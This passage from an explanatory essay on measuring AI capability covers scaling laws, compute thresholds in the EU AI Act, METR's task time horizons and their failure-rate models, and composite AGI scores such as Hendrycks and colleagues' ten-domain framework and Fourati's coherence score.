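Later checks have mostly supported that ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions considerably, and that many papers don't report them. The formula may also need changing. It adds the two terms, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the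 model's size. *Skaling* (2026) lets the terms interact. On a set of training runs called Farseer, this cut the prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. For the most distant predictions, though, it was barely more accurate than the old formula when both used the full data.

### From predicting text to other tasks

The Chinchilla law describes performance on one task, predicting the next token. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Most tokens are irrelevant to any given skill, so a model can get much better or worse at that skill with little change in the average.

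Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on those tokens. If it learns to add perfectly, its loss on them falls to zero, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00023. By the corrected formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, would lower the average loss by about 0.053. Even an almost exact prediction of that drop would not show whether the larger model can add.

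Models with similar loss can also differ widely in benchmark performance. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss only 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. One can fit a separate curve for each benchmark, but then each task has its own production function, and the law for loss provides little information about how those functions relate.

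If every model so far scores zero on a task, a curve fitted to those scores can't show how much compute a model would need to score above zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating past performance works well for tasks AI can already do a little, and badly for the rest. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could do, which didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. He thinks forecasters should start from the resources of the human brain, which he puts at about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. Developers passed 10^24 operations of training compute around 2023, so Erdil concludes that AI's algorithms are the reason it still does worse than people at some tasks.

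That argument is about system features, since it compares two systems with similar inputs and different outputs. It depends on a rough estimate of how much a brain computes, and an error of a factor of a thousand would change the conclusion. His warning about extrapolation doesn't depend on the estimate, and it matters a lot for measuring generality, because the tasks that no system can do yet are the ones a broader system would add.

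### A few capabilities, many model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted many tasks at once without training any models. They used public scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a group such as Llama-2 whose members differ mainly in size. Their idea has two steps:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

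ln[Y_i ÷ (1 − Y_i)] = b_i · S + a_i

C is training compute, S is a short list of capability scores, and Y_i is accuracy on task i. The constants θ_f and ν_f vary by family, and b_i and a_i vary by task. Families therefore differ only in how they turn compute into capabilities, and tasks differ only in which capabilities they use. With 21 families and 50 tasks, this approach would need 71 sets of constants instead of a separate curve for each of the 1,050 family-task combinations.

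The capabilities were principal components of the models' scores on eight benchmarks. Three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variance, and the first, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each model family checked, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

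To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seem to gain the ability suddenly at some size. With so many models on the chart, accuracy on unscrambling words or multiplying two-digit numbers followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the weaker models' scores predicted much of the curve. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and most of the predictions held up when it checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

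Some of the forecasts were inaccurate. Those for grade-school arithmetic problems were somewhat off when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The curve for transliterating words into phonetic symbols didn't match the actual results, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill. On AgentBench, a test of models acting as agents, a formula fitted to the weaker 80 percent of models underestimated the stronger 20 percent. Forecasts from compute alone were even less accurate, and those based on a single model family could be good for one task and bad for another.

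The successful predictions of GPT-4's score as an agent relied on GPT-4's own scores on other benchmarks. This is a useful way to estimate a missing score, but it doesn't forecast what a given amount of compute will achieve. Predicting the score of a model nobody has trained also depends on the first equation, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's compute. *Sloth* (2024) comes closer to a real production function because it predicts scores for hypothetical models from their parameter count and training data, using a few skills that all model families share.

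The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tested Ruan and colleagues' method on 19 reasoning tasks, leaving out each in turn. The method's average squared error was less than half that of a formula based on model size alone, but its error was about seven times its average on a task that involved working out when someone could have gone somewhere. The thesis also proposes an alternative that separates model size from ability. This alternative did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

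### What a budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how well a model can do after the usual further training, given the compute spent on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). Using scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for each of six benchmarks, so that 98 percent of models would score on or below it. For 10^24 operations of pretraining, the limits were 83 percent on following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

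On a broad knowledge test, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the limit reached after further training. They scored far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so most of the improvement there came from the later training. Pretrained models sometimes scored lower than others trained with less compute, whereas the limit after further training rose much more consistently with compute.

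Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against models from the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That margin allows up to 4 percent of models above the curve, twice the intended 2 percent. On competition mathematics, newer models exceeded the old limit more often. Zhang and colleagues made these checks only at compute levels that both periods covered, so the results are evidence that the curve lasts over time but provide little evidence about whether it holds at higher compute levels.

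### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Pretraining compute is only part of what developers now spend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve predicts the results better than the power laws of pretraining:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) ÷ [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

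R is the share of problems the model solves, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. As C grows, R rises from R_0 towards a ceiling A. R is halfway between the two at C_mid, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The ceiling makes this a different kind of production function from Chinchilla's, because past a certain point only a change of method can raise R much.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before the curve flattens, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the curve. Both had an average R² above 0.99. Predictions for up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics and for average scores, but varied more in coding and planning.

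A formula that fits the measured range well can still predict badly beyond it. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent and has a ceiling of 70 percent, with B = 1 and C_mid at 1,000 chip-hours. It solves 43 percent of problems after 500 hours and 50 percent after 1,000. A straight line through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the curve both give 57 percent at 2,000 hours. At 16,000 hours the line gives 77 percent, which is above the ceiling, and the curve gives 68 percent. Both papers also measure success on the kinds of problem the model was trained for, or similar ones, so a curve for mathematics problems doesn't show how much the same compute would improve tax advice.

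Run-time compute is the compute a system uses while it works on a request. The system can write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), or produce several answers and choose the most common one. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate formulas for these methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. The accuracies below come from putting the compute of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models into those formulas.

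| | Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations) | Llama-2 70B (8.4 × 10^23 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Most common of five chains of thought | 18% | 66% |

Writing out the reasoning adds 11 points for the small model and 44 for the large one. Taking five attempts multiplies the run-time compute by five but adds only 1 point for the small model and 5 for the large one. So the value of run-time compute depends on how the system uses it and on how much compute the developer used for training. Current models reason at far greater length than these older ones, but their scores are just as hard to interpret when reported without the run-time budget.

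Repeated attempts help most when they fail independently. If a system solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and its attempts are independent, at least one of five will be right 67 percent of the time. If it makes the same mistake every time, extra attempts don't help. Someone also has to be able to recognize the right answer. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to rely on this kind of substitution, using more compute in training and in use to make up for algorithms worse than the brain's.

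### How much a better design is worth

The chain-of-thought figures also show that a system feature can shift the production function. Researchers often express such shifts as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a new method reaches the same score as the old one with half the compute, its factor is 2.

Estimates of how fast this factor grows vary widely. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that in several areas of computing, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year,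 with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. Using small experiments and earlier studies, they found less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement. They attribute most of the difference to the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, because its advantage over older networks grows with compute. A laboratory with little compute would therefore have gained much less from the same research.

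This is a problem for effective compute, which is an index in the sense of the separability condition. A single factor can represent a better design only if the design is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every budget and on every task. Ruan and colleagues' formulas imply that the multiple varies. On GSM8K, chain of thought is equivalent to about 10 times the training compute for the smaller Llama-2 model and about 70 times for the larger one, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond their original data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it is equivalent to only about 5 times for the larger model. Zhang and colleagues' results also vary by task, with clear progress at a fixed budget in mathematics and slight progress, if any, on four other benchmarks. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is therefore an average that depends on which tasks were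 chosen.

Features outside the model can matter as much as its training. A harness is the software that passes a test's observations to a model, keeps a record of events and carries out the model's actions. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record of events.

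The two scores show that the harness adds 37 points to this model. They don't show that the result came from the harness rather than the model, as The Next Web's headline claimed ("OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model"). A weaker model might gain almost nothing from the same harness, just as chain of thought did less for the small Llama-2, and testing this would require scores for other models with both harnesses. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. A customer who will get OpenAI's features along with the model has more reason to care about the score that includes them, provided those features also help with work that doesn't resemble the test. Brundage suggested in 2015 that researchers speak of several "states of the art", each listed with its hardware, data and human help, and the harness should be listed too.

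### The European Union's compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" but doesn't specify a number of tasks, so the European Commission used training compute as an indicator in its July 2025 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

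The threshold is only indicative. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold meets it if it is general enough. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research and prototyping before release. The Act itself sets a second threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities great enough to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer can dispute this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

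The Commission uses training compute as a proxy for generality because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Under the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general, and the Commission takes 10^23 floating-point operations to be roughly the compute that such a model needs. By the 6ND rule, a billion-parameter model would need 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure, or 12 times Chinchilla's training data. Developers can also estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the proxy is imperfect.

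Two models in Ruan and colleagues' data show how imperfect compute is as a measure of capability. Microsoft's Phi-2 falls below the first compute threshold, while BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international group of researchers, lies above it, with 17 times as much compute as Phi-2.

| | Training compute | Knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | Multilingual (XWinograd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
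| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58% | 49% | 53% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31% | 12% | 74% |

Guessing would give 25 percent on the knowledge test and 50 percent on the multilingual one. Phi-2 is much better at knowledge and programming but scores close to chance on the multilingual test, so which model is more general depends on how much weight other languages get. Part of the explanation is that other models generated some of Phi-2's training text, and Ruan and colleagues' figure excludes the compute used to generate it. Under the Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total.

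A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater capability as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises threefold each year, after three years a given amount of compute does what 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much did before. A model trained with just under 10^25 operations could then perform like one that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^26 when the threshold was set. Given the 2024 estimate's range for the halving time, the three-year factor could be between 6 and 147. Run-time compute and harnesses raise capability further, but the thresholds count only training compute. The Act addresses part of this by requiring the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

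## Time horizons and the independence of steps

The research organization METR puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper's tasks require different kinds of knowledge. One is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes 9 minutes, and another is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes 8 hours. The horizon is in effect a point on a difficulty curve, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

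### From human time to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The other 66 were single steps that take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names. Professionals with about five years' experience spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks.

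A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. The team had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. The later paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the tasks in METR's newer suite lack a valid human time.

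Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). With h = 120 minutes and β = 1, a system has an 80 percent chance at a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance at an 8-hour one. The Epoch index infers difficulty from AI systems' scores, whereas METR uses the time people take to complete a task, so its results are in a familiar unit.

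On the original suite, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. The best horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the new suite consists of 157 HCAST tasks, five research problems and the same 66 short tasks as the original. On this suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

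Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) gives horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a system can do most of the longest tasks, it fails few tasks in the suite, and the point where its success curve crosses 50 percent lies beyond the data.

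A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works on them. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee would probably need less than 16 hours. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

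Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

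METR also does not treat work as one long task if people could divide it up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a long task, in this sense, depend on each other, as when debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the agent has to get every one right, and the chance of failing is the same at each step whatever happened before. This is the multiplication used in O-ring models of production, where one bad step spoils the product. With a failure rate of λ per minute of human time, the chance of success is

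p = exp(−λt)

An agent that is equally likely to fail at each moment of a task has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches in a row. Its chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether we count that work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

The model has only one free parameter, so unlike METR's formula, it predicts a fixed ratio between the two horizons, with the 80% horizon ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times,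 so the model mostly overestimated the 80% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's more precise estimate on the original suite was 289 minutes, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, whereas Ord's model implies 93. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 289 minutes would succeed at 94 percent of 27-minute tasks, rather than 80 percent. Matching the failure rate to the 80% horizon instead implies success at only 9 percent of 289-minute tasks.

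One explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 500 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is then 69 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The hard tasks lower the average success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it higher at long lengths.

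There is good evidence that real tasks differ in this way. METR says that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, never succeeds at another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60 percent if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people.

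Agents have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that an early version of GPT-4 had mainly repeated a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But if an agent repairs half of its mistakes, wherever they occur, its failure rate halves, so both of its horizons double and the ratio stays at 0.32. Recovery can lower the ratio only if the agent gets better at it as the task goes on, perhaps because by then it has written tests or learned how the code works.

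The shape of METR's curve may also contribute. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% horizon must be as far above the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is below it. For Claude Opus 4.5, that puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, longer than any task in the suite. A few unexpected successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the system does no worse on short tasks. The 80% horizon estimate of 27 minutes also falls in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length, so a small change in the success rate moves the estimate a long way.

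### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted evidence from a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

p = exp[−(t/s)^k]

The number s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the model is the same as Ord's original. The failure rate falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other AI systems, closer to the value for people, which would have explained its two horizons. He was puzzled that it didn't.

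The table shows what the formulas imply for a system with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. For METR's curve, β is set to match Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon.

| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

The data can't show which of the 99% figures is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result. Someone who needs a system to be right 99 times out of 100 learns little from its 50% horizon.

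A k below 1 doesn't show that the failure rate falls during a task, either. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as in the example with half-lives of 20 and 500 minutes. The β that matches Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons is about 0.58, so the proof applies to it. Each task in the suite has only one length, so nobody observes how it would have gone if it were longer.

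Repeated runs contain some of the missing information, because two runs of one task face the same difficulty. With a constant failure rate, two successes in a row at a task of length t are exactly as likely as one success at a similar task twice as long:

exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−2λt)

This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for the average over tasks, as long as the mix of easy and hard ones is the same at every length. The length at which an agent succeeds on all four of four attempts in half of all cases should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. It should be less than a quarter if the failure rate falls during a task, and more if the rate rises.

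Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that the ordinary horizon is only about 2.3 times this length on METR's original suite and 2.4 times on the newer one. This points towards a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao also made his own estimates for the five most capable systems on the original suite, using runs that METR started at different times. Under his assumptions, they all rule out a constant or falling rate.

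The newer suite gives weaker results. Only five of its ten most capable systems had enough runs from different times, and three of those five showed the same result as before. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times and used all the runs, none of the ten showed it. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound, or that tasks get harder for an AI system faster than human time grows, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for it as a two-hour task even if its mistakes don't compound. To tell which, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each version repeatedly.

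So Ord's original ratio is wrong for these tasks, but the failure rate within each task may still be roughly constant, as he proposed. Whether it is constant affects any claim about how a system would do at ten times the length, but not the horizon itself, which METR reads off a curve fitted to whole tasks.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's suite consists mostly of software work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best systems had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

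These numbers are rough. Many benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so METR estimated how long the tasks take humans. For the mathematics contests, it based its estimates on how long a contestant should spend on each question. Where it had only a system's overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite.

Epoch AI notes that tasks can differ widely even within software. People complete about 73 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use test, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40 percent. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

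If two horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. With a hundredfold gap and a doubling every four months, for example, the weaker skill remains a little over two years behind. Similar growth rates are therefore evidence that progress is broad, but not that systems are becoming more even. A single horizon gives no information about breadth, but a list of horizons for different kinds of work would give some, provided that human time predicts difficulty in each of them.

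A task's length is often a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed at it. On a test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A straight extrapolation would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, which isn't very informative about its skill. The price of freelance programming jobs also had no significant relation to o1's success. METR excludes a benchmark if, for most systems, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

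By that rule, most paid work that consists of text would have no meaningful horizon. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI systems' answers to more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Where systems succeeded on 60 percent of tasks, their success rate on tasks ten times as long was only 6.6 percentage points lower. Each doubling of length raised the odds of failure by about 8 percent. In roughly half of the job families, success had no statistically clear relation to length.

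Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's. This reflects the flatness of their curve, on which success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, more than fast progress. In their data, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to just over 70 percent in five quarters. A rise from 60 to 70 percent on such a flat curve is equivalent to a 43-fold increase in task length, or more than five doublings. With the average slope of METR's software tasks, the same rise would be equivalent to less than one doubling. Two domains may therefore have equal doubling times while their success rates improve at very different speeds, or very different doubling times while their success rates improve at the same speed.

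The flat curve may be partly an artefact. The raters estimated the durations, and random errors in their estimates would hide some of the real relation. The answers were also single pieces of text, whereas many of METR's tasks involve a long series of actions in which an early mistake can ruin the rest.

A system's time horizon also depends on how it works on a task. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for systems that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days depending on the kind of task, though several categories contained few benchmarks and the differences between categories are noisy.

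### Similar tasks are not separate evidence

The number of independent tasks limits how precisely a time horizon can be estimated. METR groups tasks into families, such as tasks that involve converting data from one format to another. A system that does unexpectedly well on one task will probably do well on others in the same family, so a second task from that family adds less information than the first.

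Suppose n tasks fall into groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r. The variance of a group's total is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated. The tasks therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of unrelated ones:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

For example, 228 tasks in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as 228 ÷ 3 = 76 independent tasks, so the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be for 228 independent tasks. The relevant correlation is between one system's results on different tasks, after allowing for task length. A general factor summarizes a different correlation, the one between benchmark scores across systems.

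METR's newer suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, or about three per family. If the tasks in each family always succeeded or failed together, the suite would amount to at most 79 separate tasks. Nobody has published the value of r needed for an exact count.

Repeated runs of the same task add even less information. METR now runs each task six times. If GPT-5 always succeeds at a third of the tasks, never at another third, and half the time at the rest, its runs on the same task have a correlation of two thirds. By the same formula, six runs give as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian's model accounts for this correlation and so gives less weight to tasks with many runs. They also test its predictions on whole families of tasks that they left out of the fitting, since otherwise a system's results on one task would help to predict its results on near-duplicates.

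When METR fits the curve, it weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of four then counts as much as two single tasks, and a family of nine as much as three. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. By the formula, it is exactly right if the correlation is 1/3 in a family of four and 1/4 in a family of nine. If the true correlations are higher, it gives large families too much weight.

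METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which means recalculating the horizon on randomly redrawn data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, always with replacement. Because a family can drop out completely or appear several times, the results vary more than they would if the 228 tasks were drawn individually. Drawing them individually would have treated related tasks as independent evidence and made the margin too narrow.

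The same bootstrap shows that a growth rate can be more certain than the horizons it is estimated from. AI systems tend to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems. An unusually easy set of tasks therefore raises every system's horizon, which changes the level of the trend more than its slope. But the bootstrap only resamples existing task families, so it can't show how the horizon would change with tasks from nursing or management. METR names these as two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States and says they are largely missing from the benchmarks it compared.

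## AGI scores and the choice of average

METR's time horizons leave out most kinds of work because its tasks are mostly software. A measure can cover more by starting from a list of human abilities instead of a list of jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities and adds up the results, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

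### Ten domains, ten points each

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points.

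| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain splits its points between narrower abilities. Reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on these, in that order, for a total of 7.

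Equal weights for the domains don't give equal weights to the abilities inside them. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while the quality of a system's synthetic voice is worth 3. Some gaps don't lower the score. Under the rules of *A Definition of AGI*, a system that is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology gets full marks for science, even if it knows no chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favor breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable.

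The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so two graders may reach different totals for the same system. In their October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100 percent unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model to check that prediction against.

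Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90 percent with zero for long-term memory storage, yet have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts and recommend publishing all ten scores. But a point adds the same amount to their total in any domain, so a high score in one can offset a low score in another.

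### Averaging over many averages

Fourati objects to this total because it lets strong domains make up for absent ones. His alternative uses the power mean, whose exponent ρ determines how much a low score drags down the result. He doesn't pick one exponent. He calculates the mean G(ρ) for every exponent from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean) and averages the results:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ G(ρ) dρ, from ρ = −1 to ρ = 1

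To calculate G(0.5) for GPT-5, one multiplies each domain score by ten to put it on a scale of 100, takes the square roots, averages them and squares the result. The ten square roots add up to about 70, so their average is 7 and G(0.5) is 49. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. His formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but his published results fit a scale from 0 to 1, where one millionth is equivalent to 0.0001 out of 100. The table uses that value with the scores above.

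| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

GPT-5's score falls from 57 to 23 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. Fourati's figures are the same or one point higher, partly because he starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, for which he reports a coherence score of 24.

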